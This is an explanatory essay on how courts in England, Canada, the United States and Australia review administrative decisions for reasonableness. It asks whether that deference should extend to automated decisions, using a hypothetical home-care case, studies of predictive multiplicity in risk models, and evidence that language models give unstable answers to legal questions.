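# Whether courts should apply reasonableness review to automated decisions in high-stakes sectors

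## Judicial review and the kinds of automated decision

In judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. "Public body" here means the agency, department, tribunal or official that the law authorises to make a decision, such as who gets a benefit, a visa or a place in a care programme. Judges often uphold decisions they would not have made themselves, so long as the result is within the range of defensible outcomes, meaning those that the law and the facts allow. Courts developed this restraint for decisions made by people. Public bodies now leave some of these decisions to computer systems, and in others a system's output settles most of the matter before an official looks at it. The term "automated decision" covers both. It is unsettled whether courts should apply the same restraint to automated decisions.

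### What a court does on review

In judicial review, a judge decides only whether a decision was lawful, whereas in an appeal on the merits, a court or tribunal decides whether it was right and can usually substitute its own decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, an official explanation for the public in England and Wales, says that the public body may therefore be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully, and that a claimant who simply thinks the decision was wrong may do better with an appeal.

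A decision can be unlawful in several ways. Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists the usual complaints: the procedure was unfair, the decision went beyond the body's legal powers, or it fell outside the range of reasonable responses open to the decision-maker. A decision-maker must also consider all the relevant factors and no others, and must not hand its discretion to someone else or commit in advance to how it will use it. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves to choose between lawful answers. An official has almost none under a statute that pays a fixed sum to everyone over 70, but a good deal under one that tells her to arrange "suitable" care.

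Courts review such choices with varying strictness. In correctness review, the court decides the question for itself and gives the original answer no deference. In reasonableness review, the court asks whether the decision is defensible, not whether it would have made the same one. Deference means accepting another body's judgment because that body made it, within limits the court sets. This pair of labels is Canadian, and Torys' *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review* (2019), a law firm's commentary, traces their modern form to the 2008 case *Dunsmuir*. English judges speak of irrationality instead. In the United States, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* explains, a statute requires courts to set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". The reasonableness, irrationality and "arbitrary and capricious" tests differ in detail, but all leave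 the decision-maker some discretion.

The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian intelligence agents who were posing as Canadians. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because she read an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees as covering him. Under *Vavilov*, courts presume that reasonableness is the standard for reviewing every part of an administrative decision. The presumption does not hold where the legislature has chosen another standard or provided an appeal, or for a few kinds of legal question, such as constitutional ones, on which the courts must have the last word. None of these exceptions applied, so the Court reviewed the Registrar's decision for reasonableness. The decision still failed, because she had not justified her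 reading against the rest of the statute, the treaties behind it or the earlier cases.

A court reviewing a decision reads the record and any written reasons. The record is the material the decision-maker had, such as the application, the evidence and the parties' arguments. English courts rarely hear witnesses on review and do not normally order the parties to hand over documents. They rely instead on the public body's duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts. Sales expects automation to strain this arrangement. A claimant may need to see a system's code, which a supplier may regard as a trade secret. Judges may also need experts to explain the code and lawyers to cross-examine those experts, which he calls alien to the traditional process.

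If the claimant wins, the court chooses among several remedies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025) lists those of England and Wales: a quashing order cancels the decision, a mandatory order compels the body to do its duty, a prohibiting order forbids an unlawful step, and a court may also declare the legal position, grant an injunction or award damages. Chambers and Partners' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025) notes that all these remedies are discretionary, and that a court can suspend a quashing order or limit its effect to the future.

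A court that finds a decision unreasonable usually sends the case back for the body to decide again. The Supreme Court of Canada treats this as the normal course, but it did not send Vavilov's own case back because the only possible answer was that he was a citizen. A court that sends a case back assumes that somebody will reconsider it. A program that runs the same facts through the same fixed steps will return the same result, so the order achieves little unless someone changes the program, corrects the facts or has the case decided another way.

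### Kinds of system

Many automated decisions involve no artificial intelligence. Williams points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that even a decision tree on a sheet of paper is an algorithm, and that public authorities have often used algorithms like this, including a form for categorising prisoners.

A rule-based system is software that applies conditions people wrote. Its programmers control every "if–then" step, so anyone who has the rules can trace a result back to the condition behind it. It can still go badly wrong. The Regulatory Review recounts that an algorithm Arkansas commissioned in 2016 to assess disabled patients reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The algorithm appears to have applied a written condition literally.

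The public may also be unable to see the rules. Australia's health department uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set the funding that older people receive for help at home. The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a "rules-based algorithm". An April 2026 commentary in the Hindustan Times, *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, nonetheless calls it a black box, because outsiders could not see how it worked. Sales identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy to protect intellectual property, readers' inability to follow code, and processes too complex for any human to understand. Publishing the rules, as the Australian department did with some of its own in October 2026, addresses secrecy but does not make an overly complex process understandable, which is the difficulty with many learned models.

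A learned model is a system that turns inputs into outputs in a way set by fitting it to data. Suppose a public body has thousands of old files, each recording the hours of care someone received. Fitting adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to those hours. The model can then give a new applicant a score or put her in a category, but if she asks why, the public body has no written condition to point to.

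Developers judge such a model by its errors on test cases, which they can count in several ways. Williams imagines a system that must pick out the suns from a set of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It picks seven shapes, four of which are suns. It therefore finds 4 of the 14 suns (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 6 of the 9 bolts (its specificity). Four of its seven picks are right (its precision), and it classifies 10 of the 23 shapes correctly (its accuracy). Which figure matters depends on which mistake does more harm. In a test for cancer, for example, a missed case may be worse than a false alarm. All of these figures describe a batch of cases, so a court cannot tell from them whether the system decided a particular claimant's case correctly.

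A language model is a learned model that produces text. It can summarise a file, propose an outcome and draft the letter that announces it. Unlike a bare score, that letter may read as reasons for the decision. But an article in The Regulatory Review warns that when users ask a model to explain an answer, there is no guarantee that the explanation reflects what produced it. The same article cites a US government count in which federal uses of generative AI, the wider category that includes language models, rose ninefold from 2023 to 2024.

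### How much a person decides

Sometimes a person makes the decision with help from an automated system. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme worked this way, according to a 2023 iTnews report, *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Software generated a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function. Staff could change the package if it did not suit the person, and an official had to sign off on the plan.

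A person may instead supervise the system without deciding individual cases. She samples its results, monitors complaints and error rates, and can have it corrected or switched off. Sometimes no person is involved. Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, automated the whole cycle from matching income data to issuing the debt notice.

Official descriptions are a poor guide to which arrangement is in force. In emails released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials say that "assessment delegates" decide how much home-care funding an older person gets, with an algorithm supplying the funding level. The delegates have less power than this suggests. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) summarises a 26 October 2026 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal watchdog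 on administration. An assessor interviews the older person, enters the answers and helps to prepare a support plan. The assessor cannot replace the algorithm's result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if she thinks it clinically inappropriate.

A person signs, in other words, and the software's output fixes the level. That makes the funding level an automated decision, whatever the paperwork calls it. Supervision was weak too: the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. (European data protection law attaches special rights, including a right to human intervention, to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Whether the law should always require a human decision-maker is a further question.)

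### What makes a sector high-stakes

A sector is high-stakes if its decisions affect things a person cannot easily do without or get back later, such as an income, permission to enter or stay in a country, care, or liberty. The harm can also occur well before a court hears the case. The Supreme Court of Canada already requires reasons to "reflect the stakes" when a decision severely affects someone's rights and interests.

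Sales's welfare example is Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. His immigration example is a "visa streaming" tool that the Home Office used to grade applications by risk. The grade significantly affected the outcome. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, announced that the Home Office would stop using the tool.

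The Australian home-care tool is the current example in health. The programme has eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year, and according to the Hindustan Times commentary, a person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman called the implementation "unreasonable" and asked for a change in the law so that assessors could override the algorithm, as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. He was assessing how the department ran the system, whereas a court applying reasonableness review would assess a particular decision. He did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound. Ministers have promised an independent review in the first half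 of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January.

These disputes often involve home care. In October 2024 Missouri changed the scoring algorithm for its home care programme, and a state spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 people could lose their care over the following year. KBIA's *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) mentions a 70-year-old woman who received 40 hours of paid help a week and, according to her legal advisers, would no longer qualify for any.

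### An invented case: the home-care claimant

In a hypothetical case, a statute requires a public body to set a person's weekly hours of home care by weighing the severity of her disability, the help available at home and her risk of harm. The statute contains no formula. The claimant cannot wash or dress without help, has a daughter who comes by most evenings, and fell twice last winter.

On these facts, anything from 20 to 30 hours is defensible. An official who gives the daughter's visits a lot of weight will settle on about 20, one who worries more about the falls will settle on about 30, and both will have complied with the statute. This statute lets the public body decide the weighting of each consideration, meaning how much it counts towards the outcome.

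Suppose the body tries three systems on her file and each time adopts the figure unchanged. A rule-based system gives 24 hours, because its table allots 18 for the severity of her disability, adds 10 for the falls and subtracts 4 for her daughter's help. A learned model, fitted to the body's past awards, gives 8 hours without explanation. A language model gives 27 hours, with a page of fluent reasons that cover all three considerations and lead to the conclusion that the falls outweigh the daughter's help.

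A court applying correctness review would work out its own figure, say 26, and would have to find all three answers wrong. Under reasonableness review, the 8 would fail regardless of what produced it. The 24 and the 27 are both within the range, so a court that looked only at the number would uphold both. A court that looked further could read the table behind the 24 and ask who chose those allotments and why. For the 27, it would find a page of text but could not tell from it whether the falls had affected the number.

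## What reasonableness review tests

A court may uphold or reject the 24 hours and the 27 hours in the home-care case depending on whether it examines the result, the reasoning behind it, or both. Courts in England, Canada, the United States and Australia all leave public bodies some room to choose, but they differ in how closely they examine result and reasoning, so an automated decision could pass in one country and fail in another.

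### England

The English test comes from the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). Parliament had let local councils license Sunday films on whatever conditions they thought fit, and the council in Wednesbury barred children under fifteen, with or without an adult. A cinema's owners argued that this was unreasonable. Lord Greene, who gave the leading judgment, said a court may check whether the council considered everything the statute required and ignored everything irrelevant. If the council did both, the court can interfere only when the conclusion is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it. Lord Greene said proving this "would require something overwhelming", and the owners lost.

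Lord Greene distinguished this from what the judges themselves might find unreasonable. Some courts might keep all children out of Sunday cinemas and others might admit them all, but Parliament had left the question to the council. His example of a decision that fails is dismissing a teacher because she has red hair. That decision could be called absurd or based on an irrelevant consideration, and Lord Greene thought the two objections overlapped.

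Lord Diplock restated the test in 1984 in the *GCHQ* case, in which civil service unions challenged a ban on union membership at the government's signals-intelligence headquarters. He sorted the grounds of review into illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. He said a decision is irrational if it is "so outrageous in its defiance of logic or of accepted moral standards" that no sensible person who had considered the question could have reached it. English lawyers usually treat a failure to consider something relevant as illegality, so irrationality in this narrow sense mainly concerns the outcome.

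Reasonableness review now tests the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the High Court treated a serious logical or methodological error as a form of irrationality in its own right. It quashed a cut in legal-aid fees because the minister had relied on a faulty statistical analysis.

A fixed formula can also be irrational, even if nobody misjudges an individual claim. Perry (2023), in *Wednesbury Unreasonableness*, discusses a 2020 case about universal credit, which depends on what a claimant earns in each monthly assessment period. When the last day of a month fell on a weekend, people with a month-end payday received two pay packets in one period and none in the next. They lost benefit in the first period and did not get all of it back in the second. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted unreasonably by not correcting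 this, since the benefit was meant to encourage work and the formula penalised some people for working.

### Canada

In *Dunsmuir* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada said that judges reviewing an administrative body's decision for reasonableness should look for "justification, transparency and intelligibility" in how the body decided, and check that the result falls within a "range of possible, acceptable outcomes" that the facts and the law can support. Some lawyers read the cases that followed as allowing courts to supply missing reasons themselves if the outcome was acceptable.

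*Vavilov* ended that. According to the core passages of the judgment, reprinted in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, a public body that is legally required to give reasons must use those reasons to justify the outcome to the person affected. It is not enough that the outcome could be justified. Under the same passages, judges should not work out the range of conclusions that were open to the body. A Canadian judge in the home-care case would therefore begin with the letter that the claimant received, rather than by deciding that anything from 20 to 30 hours is defensible.

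A court can set aside a decision because its reasoning is bad, even if the outcome is good. In *Delta Air Lines v Lukács* (2018), a transport agency had refused to hear a complaint about an airline's treatment of obese passengers. The Supreme Court of Canada set aside the refusal because the agency's analysis was unreasonable, even though the refusal might have been defensible on other grounds. A body that gives someone inadequate reasons also cannot defend its decision with internal records that she never saw.

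The Court described two kinds of serious flaw, one of which is faulty reasoning. A judge must be able to trace the steps from the evidence to the conclusion. The decision fails if the conclusion does not follow, if the reasons are circular, or if the reasons and the record do not show how the body dealt with a critical point. Reasons that repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then announce a result rarely help a judge follow the reasoning. Still, judges should not go on a "treasure hunt for error", and the claimant has to show a shortcoming that is central to the decision.

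The other kind of flaw is a poor fit with the facts and the law. The judge compares the decision with what the Court calls constraints: the statute, other relevant law, the evidence, the parties' arguments, the body's past practice and the effect on the individual. The Administrative Law Matters blog post *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* gives examples of decisions that passed this test and decisions that failed it. In *Mason*, a tribunal ruled that a man who had fired a gun at a concert could be barred from Canada under a provision on "acts of violence". He had argued that the provision covered only threats to national security, since otherwise it would catch bar fights and schoolyard fights. The Supreme Court found the ruling unreasonable, partly because the tribunal had not dealt with this argument. In *Canada Post*, an official decided that an employer's duty to inspect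 its workplaces every year did not extend to letter carriers' routes. The Court upheld his reading because he had worked through the wording, context, purpose and practical effects.

How much restraint this leaves is debatable. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, two of the nine judges in *Vavilov* thought the majority had given courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. *Mason* lends their view some support, because the Court there also faulted the tribunal for ignoring a refugee treaty that nobody had raised before it. The judges decided for themselves that the treaty mattered before asking whether the tribunal had respected it.

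Sometimes a decision comes without reasons. If the law required them, the court will generally cancel the decision and send it back. If not, the judge looks for an explanation in the record. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that if the record contains none, the analysis will centre on the outcome.

### The United States and Australia

American courts concentrate on the agency's explanation. In the *State Farm* case (1983), the federal road-safety agency had scrapped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The US Supreme Court said such a decision can be arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or took a view so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it. The agency doubted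 that automatic belts would help, because drivers could detach them, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the matter back without deciding whether scrapping the rule was a bad idea.

An explanation can pass on thin evidence. *FCC v Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned the communications regulator's decision to relax its limits on media ownership. A lower court had objected that the regulator knew too little about the effect on ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision. A court, it said, checks that the agency stayed within a "zone of reasonableness", considered the relevant issues and reasonably explained itself. The regulator had admitted the gaps in its data and had asked the public for more, and it did not need perfect statistics. (Judges are at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions,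 as in *Baltimore Gas*, also decided in 1983.)

In the leading Australian case, *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013), Ms Li needed a favourable skills assessment to get a visa. She had received an unfavourable one and was having it reviewed for errors, so her representative asked the tribunal to wait for the result. The tribunal refused, saying that she had had enough opportunities to present her case, and decided against her. The High Court of Australia held that the refusal to wait was unreasonable. Three of the judges said that a decision can be unreasonable if it "lacks an evident and intelligible justification", even if it is not as absurd as the dismissal of the red-haired teacher. The tribunal's reason did not explain why it could not wait for the one document on which the visa depended.

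Australian judges can find a decision unreasonable in two ways. They may identify a specific error in the reasoning, or they may infer from an inexplicable result that something must have gone wrong, even if they cannot say what. When a system produces a score without an explanation, only the second may be available.

### Three tests that are easily confused with it

Correctness review differs from all of these because a thoughtful, well-explained answer still fails if the court disagrees with it. Canadian courts keep it mostly for questions that need one uniform answer. Daly writes in *The Scope and Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* that a statute cannot be constitutional on Monday and unconstitutional on Tuesday because a different official has the file. Canadian courts are unusual in deferring on most questions about what a statute means. English and Australian judges generally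 decide such questions for themselves, and American judges have done so with federal statutes since *Loper Bright* (2024). Suppose the home-care software treats a daughter's occasional visits as "help available at home", and a court thinks the phrase covers only regular help. Outside Canada, the body could expect little or no deference on that point, however reasonable the 24 hours looked.

Proportionality is a more structured test, which English courts use mainly when a decision interferes with a human right. The judge asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the benefits justify the harm. The two tests can lead to different results. In the 1990s the English Court of Appeal held that the policy of dismissing gay service members was not irrational, and upheld the dismissals. In 1999 the European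 Court of Human Rights found that the dismissals violated the right to private life. It added that the irrationality test had set the threshold so high that the English judges could hardly consider whether the interference was justified.

The "reasonable person" of negligence law is a standard for conduct. A judge or jury decides whether a driver took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and gives no weight to the driver's own opinion that she did. Legal philosopher John Gardner argued that "reasonable" means "justified" in both negligence law and judicial review, and that public bodies have latitude only because several options may each be justified. Perry replies that this gives them too little latitude, because a court on review will sometimes uphold an unjustified choice, one where the reasons against it were stronger. His theory tries to explain why courts do this.

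### Perry's account: demonstrable wrongness

Judges have said little about what makes a decision one that no reasonable authority could reach. One described it as a decision that makes a judge think "my goodness, that is certainly wrong". Perry proposes a more exact test, under which a decision is unreasonable if it is demonstrably wrong. This means that the court is entitled, on the evidence before it, to conclude that the decision was wrong on the evidence the public body had.

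He calls a decision "wrong" if the reasons against it outweighed the reasons for it, counting only facts that were available at the time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him and one will kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first drug, even though one of the others would cure him. Similarly, an English court found that a parole board had acted reasonably in releasing a prisoner who had been smuggling steroids and alcohol, because the board learned about the smuggling only afterwards.

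The word "demonstrably" makes the test deferential. The court has one piece of evidence that the public body did not have, which is the body's own judgment that its decision was right. If the body knows the subject better than the court, that judgment carries some weight. Perry illustrates this with a minister who appoints someone to a commission on parades in Northern Ireland. Suppose the reasons for the appointment have a weight of 7 and the reasons against it a weight of 10, so the appointment is wrong. If the minister's judgment adds 4 to the reasons for it, the court must compare 11 with 10 and should not conclude that the appointment is wrong. In correctness review, the court would leave out the minister's judgment and compare 7 with 10.

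The example comes from *Duffy* (2008), in which the minister lost. He had appointed two active members of a lodge whose march had led to riots, though the commission's task was to settle such disputes impartially. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that no reasonable person could have expected them to be impartial. According to Perry, the court owed the minister deference, but the case against the appointments was strong enough to outweigh it.

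Hasan Dindjer, another legal scholar, has a rival theory in which the court sets upper and lower limits on the weight each consideration could have. The decision stands if some combination of weights within those limits supports it. Perry objects that a court can be fairly sure of each limit but much less sure of the overall balance. In his example, a judge is 80% confident that the reason for an appointment weighs no more than 2, and 80% confident that the reason against it weighs at least 3. No combination within those limits favours the appointment. Yet Perry calculates that, across all the possible weights, there is only a 67% chance that the reason against is heavier. A judge who needs to be 80% sure before overruling the minister should therefore let the appointment stand.

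No court could measure such weights, and Perry uses them only to show the structure of the reasoning. That structure matters for automated decisions because the added 4 stands for somebody's judgment. Perry bases deference on how reliable that judgment is, and he does not think a body deserves deference merely for being democratic. If an official adopts a score without opening the file, it is hard to say whose judgment the 4 represents. Perry's theory also fits the English test better than the Canadian one. He is explaining irrationality in the narrow sense, and he leaves the body's motives and deliberations to other grounds of review. In Canada, an outcome that is not demonstrably wrong can still fail review because of the reasons given for it.

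### What high stakes change

The Supreme Court of Canada says that reasonableness is one standard and that judges do not scrutinise some decisions harder than others. High stakes instead limit what a decision-maker can reasonably decide and increase what it has to explain. When a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the decision-maker must explain why it best reflects the legislature's intention despite the harsh consequences. Failing to mention those consequences may be enough to make the decision unreasonable. Sossin, in *The Impact of Vavilov*, treats the effect on the people concerned, especially those already vulnerable, as an important new factor in Canadian review.

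The Court has since applied this to immigration, in a case described in Mondaq's legal commentary *Don't Just Do It, Justify It*. An immigration tribunal had denied Ms Pepa an appeal against her removal from Canada because her visa had expired. The tribunal's reading of the law meant that someone could lose the right to appeal before the removal order existed, simply because her case had taken a long time. One of the tribunal's errors was failing to justify this result in light of the consequences for Ms Pepa.

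English judges describe the effect differently. They apply "anxious scrutiny" where a fundamental right is at stake, and start from the position that the body has to justify itself. Perry cites the inquiry into Bloody Sunday, the day in 1972 when British soldiers shot civilians at a march in Northern Ireland. The inquiry wanted to publish the full names of soldiers who had fired. The Court of Appeal found this unreasonable because it put the soldiers' lives at risk and the inquiry had no compelling justification. In Perry's terms, a claimant who shows that a decision endangers her life has a reason that weighs heavily against it, and the body needs a weightier reason in its favour. The American test does not formally become stricter as the stakes rise, but under *FCC v Fox* (2009), an agency that reverses a policy on which people have seriously relied must explain itself in more detail.

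In the home-care case, high stakes could have both effects. Suppose a doctor had written that another fall would probably kill the claimant. An award of 20 hours, which relies heavily on the daughter's evening visits, might then no longer be defensible, and the range might narrow to 26 to 30 hours. Even an award within that range would need a fuller explanation, because the claimant would want to know who will be there when her daughter is not.

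### The three home-care awards

On the original facts, the learned model's figure of 8 hours fails reasonableness review everywhere, because no sensible weighting of the statute's three considerations produces a number that low.

The rule-based system's figure of 24 hours is harder to judge. The outcome is defensible and the arithmetic is easy to follow, but the statute required the body to weigh the considerations in each case, and the body applied a fixed table. Lord Greene required a "real exercise of the discretion", and an English court could find that the body had unlawfully bound itself to the table, even if 24 is a rational number. In Canada, the same complaint would make the decision unreasonable. Much would depend on whether an official could have departed from the table, and in this case the body adopted the figure unchanged. An American court might be more tolerant. In *Heckler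 v Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the federal disability programme to use a published grid to decide whether people with a claimant's age, education and physical capacity could find work, although the statute called for individual decisions. The dispute would then be about the table itself, and whether the agency had explained why falls are worth 10 hours and not 15.

Taken at face value, the page of reasons that came with the language model's 27 hours would probably satisfy all four courts. An English judge who cares mainly about the outcome has little reason to look further, unless the claimant can show that the body never considered one of the factors. In Canada, the reasons matter because they are supposed to show how the body decided. If the text did not affect the number of hours, a Canadian judge could trace its logic carefully and still learn nothing about the decision.

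The tests diverge most when an award is plausible but unexplained. Suppose the learned model had instead given 22 hours, again without explanation, and nothing else in the record accounted for the figure. A US federal court would normally set the award aside, because the court may not invent an explanation that the agency failed to give. A Canadian court would do the same if the law required reasons, as it may well do when someone's care is at stake. Otherwise the court would examine the outcome and probably let the 22 hours stand. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. A judge may infer from a public body's silence that it had no good reason, but in the cases that Perry discusses, the evidence pointed entirely against the decision. In one, a council refused without explanation to let the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament keep selling its literature on a street in Penzance,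 although nobody had complained and the council's own committee had recommended consent. In the home-care case, the daughter's visits do support a lower figure, so an English court would probably uphold the 22 hours unless a statute or fairness required reasons. An Australian court would have trouble inferring an error from a plausible number alone.

### The argument for deference

These judgments concern decisions by people, and none of them sets out a case for deferring to a computer system. The following is a reconstruction of the argument that someone would need to make in order to carry the same restraint over to automated decisions:

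1. More than one outcome is defensible.
2. A court can tell whether the outcome is among them.
3. The choice among them belongs to the public body.
4. Someone accountable made that choice.

Therefore the court should defer.

If only one outcome is defensible, as in Vavilov's own case, the court has no choice between outcomes to leave to the decision-maker. If several are defensible but the court cannot tell whether this outcome is one of them, deferring means trusting the decision-maker blindly. The third premise, that the legislature gave the choice to somebody else, is why a judge who prefers 26 hours should accept 24. Lord Greene relied on this premise when he said that Parliament had put the council, not the court, in the position of judging between competing views.

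The fourth premise did not need stating when officials made all the decisions. "Someone accountable" means a person with legal authority over the decision who can change it, explain it and be held to answer for it. In Wednesbury, the elected members of the council had considered whether children should go to the cinema on Sundays. The 27 hours may be a choice that a legislature entrusted to the public body but that no one there made.

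If one of the premises fails, this argument gives the court no reason to defer. The judge still need not set the hours herself, since she could send the case back and require an official to decide it.

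## Whether variation between models is a range of defensible outcomes

The argument for deference assumes that more than one outcome is defensible, as when sensible councils disagree about letting children into cinemas on Sundays. Similarly, two equally accurate learned models may rate the same prisoner differently, one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. A public body could argue that this is the same kind of disagreement and that a court should therefore accept either rating, but models can also differ because some of them are wrong about the person.

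### Equally accurate models

Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently. This happens because developers usually choose a model by its total number of errors, and many different sets of errors add up to the same total. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each. Four models each get 75 people right, and no other model of the same simple type does better, so a developer has no reason based on accuracy to prefer any of the four. Each is wrong about a different 25 people, so everyone gets a wrong answer from exactly one model.

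Marx and colleagues propose two measures of the problem. Write $h_0$ for the model in use, $\hat R(h)$ for the share of $n$ people that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $\epsilon$ for the extra error one is prepared to overlook. The competing models, $S$, are all those of the same type with an error rate of at most $\hat R(h_0)+\epsilon$. For each of them, let $D(h)$ be the group of people about whom $h$ and $h_0$ give different answers. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different answer from the model in use:

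$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{\left|\,\bigcup_{h\in S}D(h)\,\right|}{n}$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the public body switched to a single competing model:

$$\text{discrepancy}=\frac{\max_{h\in S}\left|D(h)\right|}{n}$$

The vertical bars mean the number of people in a group, and the large union sign combines the groups for all the competing models, counting each person once. Ambiguity can involve a different competing model for each person, but discrepancy involves the same one for everyone, so ambiguity is always at least as large. In the example with 100 people, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

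How much two models disagree depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose two models decide whether each of 1,000 claimants qualifies for a benefit, and each misjudges 100 of them. If no claimant is in both groups of 100, the models disagree about 200 people. If 60 claimants are in both groups, each model makes 40 errors that the other avoids, so they disagree about 80. They cannot disagree about more than 200, because two models can give different answers to a yes-or-no question only when one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that the share of cases on which two models disagree cannot exceed $2\hat R(h_0)+\epsilon$, where $\hat R(h_0)$ is the baseline model's error rate and $\epsilon$ is the most by which the other model's error rate may exceed it.

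If the benefit depends on a fact, such as whether someone's income was below a limit, the law allows only one answer for each of those 80 people. One model must therefore be wrong about each of them, and a court that accepted either answer would accept some wrong ones. Agreement between the models does not show that they are right either, since both misjudge the same 60 people.

When a model predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, an "error" is a forecast that did not come true. A forecast can be reasonable on the available evidence and still turn out false, as when the parole board released the prisoner who was secretly smuggling steroids. With a borderline prisoner, a careful official might reasonably go either way. Two conflicting forecasts may therefore both be defensible, but that depends on the evidence about the prisoner, not on how many models produce each forecast.

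### Measured disagreement

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in eight datasets from three American studies of people awaiting trial or at risk of rearrest. For each dataset, they fitted the most accurate simple model they could find that adds and subtracts points for facts such as age and previous offences. They then looked for other models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. Between 4% and 53% of people, depending on the dataset, got conflicting forecasts.

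One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The best model was wrong about roughly a third of the 5,380 people in it. The choice of model affected the forecasts of 44% of them, and switching to a single rival could change the forecasts of 17%. Two models with the same error rate, 32.7%, made opposite forecasts about the same person. One adds 0.5 points for being 25 or younger, and the other adds 10.3.

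In the data on violent rearrest, the forecast depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. If courts treated that variation as a range of defensible outcomes, public bodies would have discretion over about twice as large a share of black defendants as of white defendants, and no statute gives a reason for that difference.

The results also depend on the method. Marx and colleagues found 44% ambiguity in the COMPAS data when they searched all models of the chosen type, but only 10% when they used standard software to produce 1,100 competing models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that measured multiplicity varies considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models count as equally good. The outcomes the law allows in someone's case should not depend on how thoroughly a developer searched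 for models or how they scored them.

A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found less disagreement. It examined possible replacements for RisCanvi, a risk tool used in Catalan prisons since 2009, whose scores inform decisions on parole and conditions of imprisonment. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 models of similar accuracy and test them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts but tended to make the same mistakes, as in the example where two models share 60 of their errors. Singh and Castillo suggest that two extra requirements may have increased agreement: they allowed only models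 in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score, and they selected for similar error rates across groups.

The 91% is an average, so it doesn't show how much the choice of model matters for the people it affects most. If $r$ of the 78 models misjudge someone, $r(78-r)$ of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree about her. When the models split 39 to 39, that is 1,521 pairs, or slightly more than half. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cut-off between the two forecasts. The models disagreed about 30% of people, and adding more models could only increase that share.

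*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring this conflict for each individual, because a system that is accurate overall may still be unreliable for a particular person. If a claimant could show in court that half of the equally accurate models would have decided her case the other way, she would have good evidence that the system's answer about her is fragile. But neither she nor the public body could use that figure to show whether the answer was defensible.

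### Language models that change their answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question even if nobody changes the model. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions based on American federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. Each question gave the facts and the best arguments for both sides, then asked who should win. Three leading models of 2024 answered every question 20 times, in identical wording and with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A fourth model, o1, which reasons at length before answering, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions tried on it, though its randomness setting could not be set to zero.

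Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause because the companies do not disclose how they run these models. One possibility is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order.

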